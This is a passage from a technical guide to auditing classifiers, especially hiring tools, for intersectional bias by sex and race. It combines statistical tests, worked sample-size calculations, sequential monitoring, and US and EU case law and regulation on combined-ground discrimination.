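This equalises the true positive rate, which is the share of qualified people the classifier selects, and the false positive rate, which is the share of unqualified people it selects. The definition allows A to take values of any kind, so A can be the pair (sex, race). A perfect predictor always satisfies the definition.

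To test for a crossed pattern in the errors, the auditor runs the earlier permutation test separately among the qualified and the unqualified:

1. Split the table by true outcome.
2. Within each part, recompute the share of women, the share of Black people and the selection rate, and use them to compute c.
3. Shuffle the predictions only among people with the same true outcome, and compare the real c with the shuffled values.
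4. Compare the error rates of men and women, and of Black and white people, since the interaction leaves those gaps out.

The perfect predictor gives everyone in a part the same decision, so both values of c are zero. But splitting the pool makes the samples smaller. The pool has only 26 qualified Black women, so if a classifier selected 80% of all qualified applicants, an interaction that lowered the selection rate for qualified Black women to about 68% would be only 2.2 standard deviations from zero.

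Even without a separate test, an auditor can work out how much of an interaction the true outcomes explain. Under equalised odds, a group's selection rate is

false positive rate + (true positive rate − false positive rate) × share qualified.

Putting this into the third-moment formula gives

c for the decisions = (true positive rate − false positive rate) × c for the true outcomes.

If a classifier has equal error rates across groups, the interaction in its decisions therefore cannot be larger than in the outcomes it predicts. If it selects 80% of the qualified and 10% of the unqualified in every group, the interaction of −0.01 in the outcomes becomes −0.007 in its decisions. An auditor who found −0.02 instead would know that the classifier treats equally qualified people differently depending on their group.

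The same expression shows why auditors have to choose a standard here. When the groups have different shares of qualified people, their selection rates can be equal only if the true positive rate equals the false positive rate, which makes the classifier no better than a lottery. A classifier that had to select 30% of every group in this pool, and otherwise made as few mistakes as possible, would reject 10 qualified white women and 10 qualified Black men, and select 10 unqualified white men and 10 unqualified Black women. It would satisfy intersectional parity but reject 29% of the qualified Black men.

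### When the recorded outcomes are biased

The defence of the perfect predictor assumes that the recorded outcomes are correct. Often the record is a judgement, such as a manager's rating, or reflects unequal scrutiny, as arrest records do. Suppose 30% of the applicants in every group can do the job, but managers wrongly rate 10 of the 36 capable Black women as unsuitable. A classifier that predicts the ratings perfectly passes the outcome-conditioned test, because the test compares its predictions with those same ratings. But it refuses 28% of the capable Black women and no other capable applicants.

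A single-attribute audit can miss this mistake even if its effects don't cancel out across groups. The mistake lowers the selection rate to 25% for Black people and 27.9% for women, while the rates for white people and men stay at 30%. The impact ratios are 0.83 for Black people and 0.93 for women, so the classifier passes the four-fifths rule on each attribute, but the ratio for Black women is 0.72. An exactly crossed pattern is harder to attribute to biased records, because managers would have to underrate white men as well as Black women, and overrate white women and Black men by matching amounts.

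*An Intersectional Definition of Fairness* extends the objection to accurately recorded outcomes. A college could predict applicants' future grades well, but poverty, chronic stress and racism may have held some of them below their potential. The paper therefore separates predicting grades from deciding whom to admit, and argues that high accuracy need not be the main goal of the decision. It calls the opposing view inframarginality, the principle that assessments of bias should take account of group differences in merit or risk.

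That argument supports equal selection rates only if potential does not differ substantially between groups, an assumption the paper states. The paper also allows exceptions for legitimate differences, such as the department that students apply to. A practical difficulty remains, because a hospital or a lender has to act on people's present condition, whatever caused it. Evidence about how the outcomes arose can narrow the disagreement. A record of whether a borrower repaid a loan depends less on an assessor's opinion than a supervisor's rating does, although the terms of the loan may have affected repayment.

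### How a model responds to attributes it never receives

A model that receives neither sex nor race as an input can still discriminate by them, because other inputs can act as proxies, meaning that they carry information about an attribute. A first name often indicates sex, an address can indicate race, and membership of a Black sorority (a university women's society) indicates both. People who say that a model "encodes" race may mean only that race can be predicted from its inputs or internal calculations. Such a correlation doesn't require the model to contain anything like a concept of race.

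A model can produce an interaction from two proxies that each indicate only one attribute. Suppose that sex and race are independent and evenly divided, that a name indicates the right sex 90% of the time, and that an address independently indicates the right race 90% of the time. The model selects applicants whose name and address suggest a Black man or a white woman. A Black woman is selected when exactly one of the two proxies is wrong, which happens 18% of the time. The selection rate is also 18% for white men, and it is 82% for Black men and white women, but the rate for each sex and each race is still 50%.

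If a model receives neither sex nor race and applies one fixed rule, a non-zero Δ_L proves that its inputs, taken together, have a Lancaster interaction with sex and race. The interaction for the decisions is the sum of this interaction over all the combinations of inputs that lead to selection, so a rule that uses only those inputs cannot create an interaction if the inputs have none.

A detected dependence doesn't prove why the model uses the inputs that produce it. A model might select few Black women because it penalises sorority membership, or because it rewards a certificate that the job requires and few Black women in the pool hold. Both can produce the same table of groups and decisions. In *Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)*, Popoola and Sheppard (2026) survey research on whether a model's explanations treat groups alike, and similarly conclude that observed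 data cannot settle this without causal assumptions. Their example is a model that approves two loan applicants who are identical except for their group, but counts debt more heavily against one of them, so the decisions are equal even though the reasoning is not.

An auditor with access to the model can learn more by changing an input and running it again. The auditor has to change the proxies for the protected attribute, because altering a person's recorded sex would leave every decision the same if sex isn't an input to the model.

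### Combined claims in American courts

American courts faced this question long before fairness audits of classifiers existed. In 1976 a federal district court in Missouri heard a suit by five Black women against General Motors. The Eighth Circuit described the facts in *DeGraffenreid v. General Motors Assembly Div., St. Louis* (1977). Before 1970 the company's St. Louis plant had employed one Black woman, a janitor. It had kept women out of most assembly-line work, and none of the women it employed to make car seats and upholstery were Black. By late 1973 about 8,500 people worked at the plant, 155 of them Black women. In January 1974 the company laid off everyone hired after May 24, 1968, including every Black woman except the janitor.

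The plaintiffs sued under Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964, the main federal law against employment discrimination. The district court ruled that they could claim race discrimination, sex discrimination or either in the alternative, "but not a combination of both". It held that a combined claim would be a "super-remedy" that Congress had not intended. It also worried about creating new protected classes "governed only by the mathematical principles of permutation and combination". The Eighth Circuit said it did not entirely agree with this reasoning, but it upheld part of the result on other grounds.

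Kimberlé Crenshaw, the law professor who introduced the term "intersectionality", made the case central to her 1989 article. She pointed out that General Motors had hired women during the years when it hired no Black women, and that the district court had treated the white women's jobs as evidence against sex discrimination. She argued that Black women could win only to the extent that their experience matched that of white women or Black men. She compared discrimination to traffic at a crossroads, where cars from one direction or several can cause an accident. She also wrote that she had found no court that had barred a white man from combining race and sex in a claim of reverse discrimination.

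*DeGraffenreid* was about which claims a worker may bring, and its statistics did not balance on each attribute. The Fifth Circuit's *Jefferies v. Harris County Community Action Association* (1980) matches the crossed pattern more closely. Dafro Jefferies, a Black woman, had applied for several promotions at a non-profit organisation in Texas. Men or non-Black women had received every position. Two field representative posts opened that a white woman and a Black man had previously held, and the organisation gave one of the posts to another Black man.

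The trial court tested one attribute at a time. It found no race discrimination, because the successful candidate was Black, and no sex discrimination, partly because women held 16 of the 36 supervisory positions. The Fifth Circuit agreed about race but sent the sex claim back for further findings, and held that the trial court should also have considered race and sex together. It said that when a plaintiff alleges discrimination against Black women, the good treatment of Black men and white women is "irrelevant" to whether it occurred. The judges relied on the word "or" in Title VII's list of race, colour, religion, sex and national origin, and on the House of Representatives' refusal to insert "solely" before "sex". They added that courts already protected women with young children as a subgroup of women, so excluding a subgroup defined by race would be illogical.

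The Ninth Circuit ruled similarly in *Lam v. University of Hawai'i* in 1994. According to *Lam's Legacy*, the lower court had reasoned that the head of an appointments committee could not be biased against Asian women, since the university had considered an Asian man and a white woman favourably. The Ninth Circuit rejected this, holding that bias against Asian women cannot be reduced to bias against women plus bias against Asian people. An auditor who tests one attribute at a time makes the same inference as the lower court when they treat good results for Asian men and white women as proof that Asian women are treated fairly.

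These decisions concerned people who said an employer had singled them out. The Tenth Circuit's *Frappied v. Affinity Gaming Black Hawk, LLC* (2020) extended combined claims to disparate impact. After buying a Colorado casino, a company dismissed many of its employees and advertised 59 jobs. Eight of the nine plaintiffs were women over 40, who alleged discrimination against older women. The Tenth Circuit became the first federal appeals court to hold that Title VII covers a combination of sex and age, although age itself falls under a different statute. It revived the women's disparate impact claim under Title VII but upheld the dismissal of their disparate treatment claim under the same statute.

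The judgment also changes which groups to compare. An older woman must show that she was treated worse than an older man. The Tenth Circuit took this focus on individuals from *Bostock v. Clayton County*, a Supreme Court decision of the same year. By the same logic, a Black woman would compare herself with a Black man. Suppose a model receives each applicant's sex and race and selects only Black men and white women. A rejected Black woman would have been selected if she were a man, so her sex was a cause of the decision, and she could bring an ordinary sex discrimination claim without any new category. A rejected white man could make the same argument by pointing to the white women, and the Supreme Court confirmed in 2025 that Title VII applies the same standard to members of majority groups.

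Balanced totals would not give the employer a defence either. In *Connecticut v. Teal* (1982), the Supreme Court held that an employer could not justify a test that screened out Black candidates by showing that enough other Black candidates were eventually promoted. The Tenth Circuit cites *Teal* for the principle that favouring some members of a group does not justify discriminating against others.

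When a model works through proxies and never receives sex as an input, it is harder for a plaintiff to prove that sex caused the decision, and disparate impact becomes the more natural claim. Claims based on a combination of three attributes are also less secure. In *Judge v. Marsh* (1986), a federal district court in Washington limited the reasoning in *Jefferies* to one additional characteristic because it feared that the number of subgroups would become unmanageable.

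### The Parris ruling in Europe

The Court of Justice of the European Union took a position closer to the Missouri district court's. David Parris, a lecturer at Trinity College Dublin, belonged to a pension scheme that paid a survivor's pension only if the member had married or entered a civil partnership before turning 60. Irish law did not recognise same-sex partnerships until 2011, when he was already past that age, so a gay man of his generation could not meet the condition.

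The court found no unlawful discrimination by sexual orientation or age, largely because EU law leaves marital status and its benefits to the member states. According to the case report *ECJ 24 November 2016, case C-443/15 (Parris), Sex discrimination* (2017), the court then held that a rule cannot discriminate through the combined effect of two grounds if it does not discriminate on either ground "taken in isolation".

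Read literally, the ruling would defeat a claim based on the crossed pattern alone, because equal rates on each attribute leave no statistical disparity on either ground. If the model used sex itself, a court could still find direct discrimination based on sex alone by comparing a Black woman with a Black man. The ruling is a more serious obstacle when a neutral-looking rule produces the disparity.

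Howard (2024) argues in *Intersectional discrimination and EU law* that the court should revisit its decision in *Parris*. She gives the example of an employer who hires young men and older women but refuses young women because he expects them to have children. Separate claims of age and sex discrimination could both fail. The court did not follow its adviser in *Parris*, Advocate General Juliane Kokott, who had argued that EU law must cover combined grounds and that the justification for a combined disadvantage should face a stricter review. Howard observes that Kokott's reasoning was not entirely consistent, because she found discrimination on each ground but then described neither as discriminatory by itself.

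The Pay Transparency Directive of 2023 has since recognized some intersectional discrimination, which it defines as discrimination based on a combination of sex and one or more other protected grounds. This definition covers a pay gap that affects only Black women, but not Parris's combination of age and sexual orientation. Because the directive concerns pay, it also does not settle the status of a hiring classifier.

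The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, treats hiring tools as high-risk. Providers must examine training and test data for biases that could harm fundamental rights or lead to discrimination that EU law prohibits, and must take steps to detect and reduce them. The Act does not specify a fairness measure or which groups to compare, so a provider could check each attribute separately and argue that, under *Parris*, nothing more counts as prohibited discrimination. A regulator could reply that the Act also covers biases that could harm fundamental rights, which is a broader category. These duties were originally due to start in August 2026, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying them for hiring tools, to December 2027 at the latest.

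### What enforcers and audit rules compare

In the United States, routine checks under the four-fifths guidelines would miss the pattern. In questions and answers from 1979, the federal agencies told employers that they need not compare subgroups such as Black women and white men, though the apparent exclusion of a subgroup might suggest discrimination. The EEOC later accepted claims based on two or more protected characteristics in its compliance manual, which the Tenth Circuit quotes. An employer could therefore follow the guidelines and still face a valid claim of this kind.

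The federal government may not pursue that claim. President Trump ordered agencies in April 2025 to deprioritise disparate-impact enforcement, and the EEOC told its staff to close, by the end of that September, charges that rested only on disparate impact. Withdrawing the guidelines, as OPM has already done in its own rules, continues this policy. Workers can still sue under Title VII, because Congress wrote disparate impact into the statute in 1991 and none of these actions repeals it.

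States can also act under their own laws. California amended its employment discrimination law, effective January 2025, to cover any combination of protected characteristics. Since January 2026, Illinois has barred employers from using AI in ways that have a discriminatory effect. Its human rights department drafted detailed rules on how employers must notify workers, but the Washington Legal Foundation (2026) reports that the department had postponed them as of June.

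New York City's Local Law 144 is the clearest example of a rule that requires auditors to compare combinations of sex and race. An employer may not use an automated hiring or promotion tool unless an independent auditor has examined it within the past year and the employer has published a summary. Inside Privacy's *NYC Artificial Intelligence Rule to Take Effect July 5, 2023* sets out the required calculations, which cover each sex, each racial or ethnic category and each combination of the two. For the mild version of the 1,000-applicant pool, the published summary would show an impact ratio of 0.51 for Black women, compared with 1.00 for women overall and 1.00 for Black people overall.

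The law sets no minimum ratio, so an employer can publish that result and keep using the tool. Enforcement has also been weak. The state comptroller criticised it in an audit, and DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) predicts that the criticism will increase pressure on the city's consumer department to enforce the law more actively. The required ratios are calculated from selections or scores without accounting for qualifications, so the perfect predictor in the crossed case would get the same figures as a biased classifier.

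The law's treatment of small groups matters more for the crossed pattern than for most disparities, because an interaction changes the smallest group's rate the most. In a pool of 1,000 applicants, selecting three more or three fewer people from each group shifts the selection rate by 20 points for a group that makes up 1.5% of the pool, but by less than one point for a group that makes up 45%. The auditor may leave the smaller group out of the impact ratios because it is below the 2% limit. The summary must still give that group's selection rate and number of applicants, so readers can calculate the missing ratio.

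The calculation leaves out other combinations. The rule takes its categories from federal workforce reports, which count everyone of Hispanic or Latino ethnicity in a single category whatever their race, so Black and white Hispanic women share a category. The rule has two sex categories and none for non-binary applicants. It does not require figures for age, disability, religion or sexual orientation, alone or in combination, so the audit would not show the older women in *Frappied* as a group. The earlier classifier that selects applicants with an even number of three attributes (being a woman, being Black and being disabled) would have a ratio of 1.00 in every required category, even though it refuses every non-disabled white woman and every disabled Black woman.

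## Applying the test to a deployed classifier

New York's rule requires employers to publish group figures that are enough to calculate a hiring tool's Lancaster interaction for any two races. Distinguishing an interaction from chance is harder, and so is knowing what an auditor can claim after finding none.

### The audit in order

1. Before looking at any results, write down which decision to audit, who belongs to the population, which attributes to combine and how large a disparity to tolerate.
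2. Draw a random sample from the log of decisions, with one decision per person.
3. For every intersectional group, list the number of people, the selection rate and a confidence interval. Give people with an unknown attribute their own row.
4. Test the decision against the attribute pair by shuffling the predictions.
5. Report the gap between the sexes, the gap between the races and the Lancaster interaction separately.
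6. If true outcomes are available, repeat steps 3 to 5 among people with the same outcome.
7. Correct the p-values for the number of tests.

The first step keeps an auditor from testing pairs until one gives a significant result. Ten yes/no attributes form 45 pairs, so an auditor who tested every pair on a fair classifier would get about two significant results by chance. The auditor also has to set the tolerance before seeing the rates, because anyone who has seen them can always choose a tolerance that the classifier meets.

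A chi-squared statistic is a good choice for step 4. For the interaction in step 5, the auditor can use c if both single-attribute gaps are close to zero. Otherwise, the contrast divided by its standard error is safer.

Step 6 is often impossible. An employer learns how well people perform only after hiring them, so nobody knows how many rejected applicants were qualified. The decision can also change the outcome. Wastvedt, Huling and Wolfson (2023), in *An intersectional framework for counterfactual fairness in risk prediction*, studied a model that a health system in the American Midwest used in deciding which COVID-19 patients to transfer to dedicated hospitals. If such a model correctly flags 100 patients and treatment keeps 40 of them from getting worse, those 40 look like false alarms in the records. Wastvedt and colleagues therefore estimated the error rates from untreated patients,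 giving more weight to those who had been likely to receive treatment, which only works if every group contains enough untreated patients.

Without outcome data, an auditor can compare people with the same legitimate qualifications. *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* describes a test for rankings that removes the part of the ranking and of the protected attributes that the qualifications predict, then measures the remaining dependence. Any bias in how the qualifications were measured also affects the test.

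### A worked audit

Take the mild version of the earlier example, with 1,000 applicants, an overall selection rate of 30% and c = −0.01. Step 3 gives this table, with 95% Wilson intervals, which behave better in small groups than the textbook formula:

| Group | Applicants | Selected | Selection rate | 95% interval |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| White men | 450 | 125 | 27.8% | 23.8% to 32.1% |
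| White women | 350 | 115 | 32.9% | 28.1% to 37.9% |
| Black men | 80 | 34 | 42.5% | 32.3% to 53.4% |
| Black women | 120 | 26 | 21.7% | 15.2% to 29.9% |

The chi-squared test of the decision against the attribute pair has a p-value of about 0.006, so the auditor rejects intersectional parity. The parts are:

- The gap between men and women is zero, give or take 5.7 percentage points.
- The gap between Black and white people is zero, give or take 7.1 points.
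- The interaction contrast is −25.9 points, with a 95% interval from −40.5 to −11.3. The p-value of the Lancaster test is about 0.0006.

That makes four tests. Under Holm's correction, the smallest p-value must be below 0.05/4 = 0.0125 and the next below 0.05/3 = 0.0167, and both are. If the auditor repeated all four tests among the qualified and the unqualified, there would be 12, and the limits would fall to 0.0042 and 0.0045. The interaction would still be significant, but the overall test would not. This would matter little here, since a non-zero interaction already rules out intersectional parity. With many more tests, the auditor would also need more shuffles, because 999 shuffles cannot produce a p-value below 0.001.

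### How many decisions to sample

The estimated contrast adds and subtracts four selection rates, so its variance is the sum of their variances. If all four rates are near the overall rate q, that sum is about q(1 − q)/n times the sum of the reciprocals of the group shares. When both single-attribute gaps are zero, the true contrast is c times the same sum of reciprocals. The contrast divided by its standard error is therefore about

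|c| × √(n · Σ(1/share) / [q(1 − q)]).

A two-sided test at the 5% level rejects when this ratio exceeds 1.96. It does so 80% of the time if the expected ratio is 0.84 higher, at 2.80. Squaring 2.80 gives 7.85, and solving for n gives

n ≈ 7.85 · q(1 − q) / (c² · Σ 1/share).

In the worked example the reciprocals add up to 25.9, so the auditor needs about 640 people. A permutation test based on c needs slightly more, about 660, because sex and race are correlated in this pool.

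Now suppose the shares are 49% white men, 47% white women, 2% Black men and 2% Black women. The overall rate is still 30% and Black women are still 8.3 points below it, but |c| is now 0.0017, so the auditor needs about 5,700 people. That sample would include only 114 Black women and 114 Black men, not many more than the 77 and 51 in the sample of 640.

If the log records sex and race, the auditor can avoid most of this work by sampling each group separately. About 220 people from each of the four groups, 880 in all, would give the same power as the random sample of 5,700. The auditor must then weight the groups by their real shares before computing c or comparing men with women.

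An ordinary chi-squared test on the four groups replaces 7.85 with 10.9 because it tests for three possible departures from parity instead of one. It therefore needs about 40% more people, or roughly 880 in the first example and 7,900 in the second, but it also detects gaps between men and women and between Black and white people.

Often the auditor has only a short log to work with. The auditor can then use the formula to find the smallest interaction that the test would detect 80% of the time with that many applicants. With 1,000 applicants in the first example, it is |c| = 0.008, which would put the selection rate for Black women at 23.4%.

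### When the test finds nothing

With a random sample of only 200 applicants from the same pool, the test would miss the interaction about two times in three. An employer who then accurately reported "no significant disparity" would still mislead people about the classifier.

Himmelreich, Lum and colleagues (2024), in *The Intersectionality Problem for Algorithmic Fairness*, describe this as a choice about the burden of proof. An "optimist" presumes that the model is fair until the data show otherwise, while a "pessimist" presumes that it is unfair. The optimist's rule may reward developers for collecting little data. To test this, Himmelreich and colleagues trained models on growing fractions of 18 datasets. The optimist's score mostly improved with more data, which suggests that this incentive is weak in practice.

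That finding does not apply well to audits. In the experiments, the extra data also went into training and tended to improve the model. Sampling more decisions from a deployed classifier makes its faults easier to detect but does not change the classifier, so an employer under the optimist's rule still does best with a small sample.

In an equivalence test, the null hypothesis is that the interaction is at least as large as the tolerance, and the auditor rejects it if the whole 90% confidence interval lies inside the tolerance range. This amounts to two one-sided tests at the 5% level, one for each end of the tolerance range. In the worked example, a shift of three selections per thousand applicants stays just within the four-fifths rule when the single-attribute rates are equal, so a reasonable tolerance is |c| < 0.003. Even if the true interaction is zero, the auditor needs about 7,700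 people for an 80% chance of rejecting the null hypothesis.

A small interaction is not enough to certify the classifier, which might still favour men of every race. To certify the four-fifths rule for all four groups, the auditor can test every pair of groups and require each ratio to be significantly above 0.80. The auditor doesn't need to correct for multiple comparisons, since the classifier passes only if every ratio meets this requirement. But 1,000 applicants are too few. If the selection rate in the sample were exactly 30% in every group, the one-sided 95% lower limit for the ratio between Black men and Black women would be only 0.70. Raising that limit to 0.80 would take more than 2,600 applicants, even with equal rates in the sample.

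Wastvedt and colleagues also start from the assumption that a model exceeds the tolerance. They shuffled the patients' ages and races together and counted how often the observed disparity exceeded a shuffled one by more than the tolerance. A low enough proportion is evidence against that assumption. They evaluated the COVID-19 model on 3,519 patients in six groups, with a tolerance of 0.1. The model failed on the average and the largest difference in error rates between groups, but passed on a measure of how much those differences vary. Most of the disparity was between older and younger patients.

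Their rule is too lenient in at least one simple case. The shuffled disparities are absolute values, so adding them to the tolerance raises the pass mark above it. In a large sample with only two groups, a model whose true disparity equals the tolerance would pass about half the time, but a 5% test should pass it 5% of the time. A confidence interval for the signed difference avoids the problem.

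### The statistic and the harm

A larger test statistic does not mean that people are worse off. The p-value shrinks as the sample grows, even if no selection rate changes. The kernel statistic, 8c², doesn't depend on sample size in that way, but it depends on how common the groups are. Black women lose 8.3 points in both sample-size examples, yet 8c² is 36 times smaller in the pool where they make up 2% of applicants.

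*Overcoming the Resolution Limit* (2026) proposes a score that is in the same units as the disparity and allows for noise. Its "significant excess" is the distance from zero to the nearer end of the confidence interval, or zero if the interval includes zero. For the contrast in the worked example, it is 11.3 points. This is a useful cautious estimate, but it grows with the sample size. With 10,000 applicants and the same selection rates, the interval would be narrower and the excess would be about 21 points. If two vendors' tools had the same disparity, this score would therefore favour the one with less data.

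The auditor should report the four rates, the number of people affected and what the decision meant for them. The last of these is needed because statistics based on the table can't show how the harm of losing a job interview compares with that of being denied parole. Here, Black women lose ten selections, more than a quarter of those they would have had at parity. White men also lose ten, but that is about one in 14 of theirs.

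### Groups too small for ordinary tests

Each added attribute multiplies the number of groups. Himmelreich and colleagues count 2,592 groups in a hypothetical European audit with three yes/no attributes, one attribute with three values, nine ethnic backgrounds and twelve nationalities. Many of those groups would have few members or none. In New York's example, the screener selected 7 of 17 Native American women, so the Wilson interval for their selection rate runs from 22% to 64%.

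Himmelreich and colleagues reject the size-weighted tolerance of Kearns and colleagues, partly because it gives developers a reason not to collect data. If a model is right for 15% of a group and 85% of everyone, the gap weighted by group size is 0.007 when the group is 1% of the data and 0.14 when it is 20%. Adding more members of the group to the data therefore makes the same model look worse. Himmelreich and colleagues would instead require the same minimum accuracy for every group, after allowing for sampling error. A minimum makes sense for accuracy but suits selection rates less well, because there is no obvious minimum share of a group that an employer should hire, and the purpose is usually to compare groups.

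Their formula also relies on the normal approximation, which is unreliable for the smallest groups. If a group has one member and the model classifies that person correctly, the estimated standard error is zero, so even the pessimistic estimate of the group's accuracy is 100%.

Ferrara, Cozzi and colleagues (2025) criticise this reliance in *Size-adaptive Hypothesis Testing for Fairness* and propose two tests. Each compares one group's selection rate with everyone else's. If there are at least 30 selected and 30 refused people both inside and outside the group, the auditor uses a Wald test, which divides the gap between the two rates by its standard error. Otherwise the auditor uses a Bayesian test, which starts from a flat prior (one that favours no particular rates), updates it with the data, and rejects parity if the resulting 95% interval for the gap excludes zero.

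The difference is plain in the Adult dataset, where a model predicts who has a high income. One group of girls under 18 had only two members in the test data. The Wald interval put their gap between −20.4 and −19.2 points, which is far too narrow for a sample of two. Resampling the data (the bootstrap) gave the same interval. The Bayesian interval ran from −19.0 to +48.8 points.

Ferrara and colleagues also work out how large a group must be for their test to find it disadvantaged. If a classifier refuses 90% of people, the smallest group the test can find disadvantaged has 35 members, all of them refused. At a refusal rate of 30%, six refusals in a group of ten are enough. In about half of repeated splits of the COMPAS data, a fixed threshold of 10 points flagged one small group that their test never flagged. In the Adult data, their test flagged a large group whose gap was below the threshold.

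Testing the groups one by one can still miss a three-way dependence. In the worked example, the Wald test for Black men gives a p-value of about 0.018. Only 26 Black women were selected, so the auditor uses the Bayesian test for them, which gives an equivalent figure of about 0.03. Holm's correction for four groups requires at least one value below 0.0125, so the auditor would flag none of the groups. The Lancaster test detects the interaction because it combines the evidence from all four groups.

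An auditor can also estimate a small group's rate partly from larger groups that resemble it. Foulds, Islam and colleagues (2018), in *Bayesian Modeling of Intersectional Fairness*, recommend a hierarchical logistic regression, which predicts each group's rate from its separate attributes and then adjusts that prediction as far as the data justify. The researchers tried to recover the largest log ratio between groups from 1% of the data. In Adult, the average error was 2.1 with raw rates, 0.74 with a flat-prior model of the kind that Ferrara and colleagues use, and 0.34 with the hierarchical model. In COMPAS, the three errors were 0.54, 0.49 and 0.39, but a Bayesian logistic regression with no interactions did best, at 0.21.

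These improvements are large, but the hierarchical model also shrinks the interaction, because it pulls every small group towards the rate that its separate attributes predict. In the worked example, a logistic regression without interactions predicts 30% for all four groups and finds no disparity. The hierarchical model would put Black women somewhere between 21.7% and 30%. It is a sensible way to estimate rates for many sparse groups whose disadvantages mostly add up, but an auditor looking for a crossed pattern should publish the raw counts beside the model's estimates.

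The two Bayesian papers also seem to reach conflicting conclusions about the flat-prior model. Ferrara and colleagues describe its intervals as calibrated at any sample size. Foulds and colleagues found that its range of plausible values missed the true value on artificial data modelled on Adult. This may be partly because Ferrara and colleagues estimate one group's gap, while Foulds and colleagues estimate the worst ratio among all groups, which noise tends to exaggerate. But a flat prior can distort the estimate for a single group too, because it has the same effect as adding two people to the group, one selected and one refused. The classifier predicted a high income for neither of the two girls in Adult, yet their estimated rate under this prior is 25%, above the 20% for everyone else.

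### Missing and inferred attributes

Employers often don't know their applicants' race. If some people leave the question blank, dropping them from the audit is safe only when, within each group, those who answer and those who don't have the same selection rate. Suppose that 34 of the 94 rejected Black women in the worked example left it blank and everyone else answered. The remaining 86 Black women would have a selection rate of 30.2%, and the table would no longer show their disadvantage. This could easily happen if the employer asks for demographic details late in the process, after some applicants have been rejected. A separate row for people of unknown race would show 34 applicants and no selections. Wastvedt and colleagues left out patients whose age or race was missing, as many studies do.

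Some auditors fill the gap by inferring sex from first names, or race from surnames and addresses. If the errors are random, they weaken the interaction. When a method gets sex wrong with probability e1 and race wrong with probability e2, whatever the person's true group and whatever the decision, the measured interaction is

(1 − 2e1)(1 − 2e2) × c.

If 10% of the labels for each attribute are wrong, the measured interaction shrinks from −0.01 to −0.0064. The errors also mix the groups, so the measured selection rate for Black women rises from 21.7% to 25.4%, and the lowest impact ratio rises from 0.51 to 0.72. The auditor then needs about 1,900 people to detect the interaction, three times as many as with correct labels. Random errors of this kind can hide an interaction, but they never create one in a fair classifier.

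Errors in inferred race or sex can exaggerate a gap when they share a cause with the decision. For example, a classifier might select 40% of applicants from one district of a city and 20% from another of equal size. Half the applicants are Black and half are white, with 70% of Black applicants living in the second district and 70% of white applicants in the first. The true selection rates are 34% for white applicants and 26% for Black applicants, but an auditor who inferred race from district would report a gap of 20 points instead of 8. Auditors can check for this by asking a random subsample for their actual sex and race, then comparing the results with those based on the inferred attributes.

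### Scores, cut-offs and human reviewers

Many deployed models produce a score, and someone else sets the cut-off. Average scores are a poor guide to the resulting decisions. *Overcoming the Resolution Limit* proves that the gap in average scores between two groups can be close to zero while the gap in decisions is close to 100 points, and that the reverse can also happen. If every white woman and Black man scores 0.51 and everyone else scores 0.49, the scores differ by only 0.02, but a cut-off of 0.50 selects all the white women and Black men and no one else. The auditor should therefore test the decisions at the cut-off in use, and also test the scores with a Gaussian kernel if the cut-off might change.

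If people review the model's output, the auditor can test either the model's decisions or the reviewers' decisions. Suppose a recruiter interviews half of the applicants the model selects from each group. The impact ratios stay the same, but the overall rate falls to 15% and c to −0.005, and the required sample rises from 640 to about 1,550. An audit of interviews can therefore miss an interaction that an audit of the model's output would catch. Reviewers can also introduce a disparity by treating the groups differently, and an audit of a fair model's output would miss it. Logging both decisions shows whether a disparity began with the model or the reviewers. Reviewers who see only the people the model selected can't correct wrongful refusals.

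### Monitoring a classifier over time

A deployed classifier makes new decisions every day, so an auditor may want to repeat the test. If the auditor tests a fair classifier on a fresh sample every month at the 5% level, the chance of at least one false alarm within a year is 46%. *Monitoring of Static Fairness* (2025) distinguishes monitors whose output is correct with high probability at each step from monitors whose output is correct with high probability at all steps together. Only the second kind lets an auditor look at the results every day and stop on the first bad one.

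Chugg, Cortes-Gomez and colleagues (2023) give a way to keep that promise in *Auditing Fairness by Betting*. An imaginary gambler bets that the classifier is unfair, and the gambler's winnings measure the evidence. Their basic version compares the average prediction for two groups. A version for the interaction contrast could work as follows:

1. Start with a wealth of 1.
2. In each round, take the next decision from each of the four groups, counting a selection as 1 and a refusal as 0.
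3. Choose a stake between −1/2 and +1/2 before looking at them.
4. Calculate Black women − white women − Black men + white men, multiply the result by the stake, add 1, and multiply the wealth by the total.
5. Report an interaction if the wealth ever reaches 20.

If the contrast is zero, no strategy for choosing stakes makes the expected wealth grow. Ville's inequality then limits the chance that the wealth ever reaches 20 to 1 in 20. If there is an interaction, the gambler learns from past rounds which way to bet, and the wealth tends to grow exponentially.

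With the rates in the worked example, a gambler who knew the best stake from the start would need about 80 rounds on average. Each round uses a different Black male applicant, so 80 rounds take about 1,000 applicants in total. A gambler who has to learn the stake needs more. A single test of fixed size needs 640 applicants, but the gambler can stop at any time.

Chugg and colleagues also extend their tests to data collected for another purpose, provided that the auditor can account for each person's chance of being included. Another version flags only gaps larger than a set tolerance. They tested the methods on credit, census and insurance data, and the methods still worked when the model was retrained during testing.

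For a classifier that outputs scores, *Sequential Kernelized Independence Testing* (2022) provides a betting-based test that uses a kernel measure of dependence between two variables. An auditor could treat the pair of attributes as one variable and the score as the other. *Sequential Kernel-based Conditional Independence Testing via Adaptive Betting* (2026) tests whether two variables are independent given a third, so an auditor could use it to repeat the comparison among people with the same true outcome.

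A hospital that has already checked its model may care more about when the model changes. *KAISEN* (2026) applies CUSUM to gaps in error rates between patient groups. CUSUM keeps a running total of how far a statistic has drifted from its usual value and raises an alarm when the total passes a limit. It will eventually raise a false alarm, so users set the average time between false alarms instead of the chance of ever having one. *KAISEN* describes this work as an initial probe, not a validated clinical tool.

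Busy and quiet periods can make the shuffling test unreliable, as Rubenstein and colleagues showed. Their wild bootstrap needs a setting for how long neighbouring observations stay related, which they fixed at 20 observations. An employer with 500 applicants a week would need a far larger value. If the busy and quiet periods follow the calendar, it is simpler to shuffle predictions only among people who applied in the same week. The betting test can likewise draw all four decisions of a round from one week, so that a week with many vacancies raises all four rates equally and leaves the contrast at zero.

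Each new version of the model needs its own audit. If c is +0.01 before an update and −0.01 after it, with the same pool and overall selection rate, then in the combined log every group has a selection rate of 30%.
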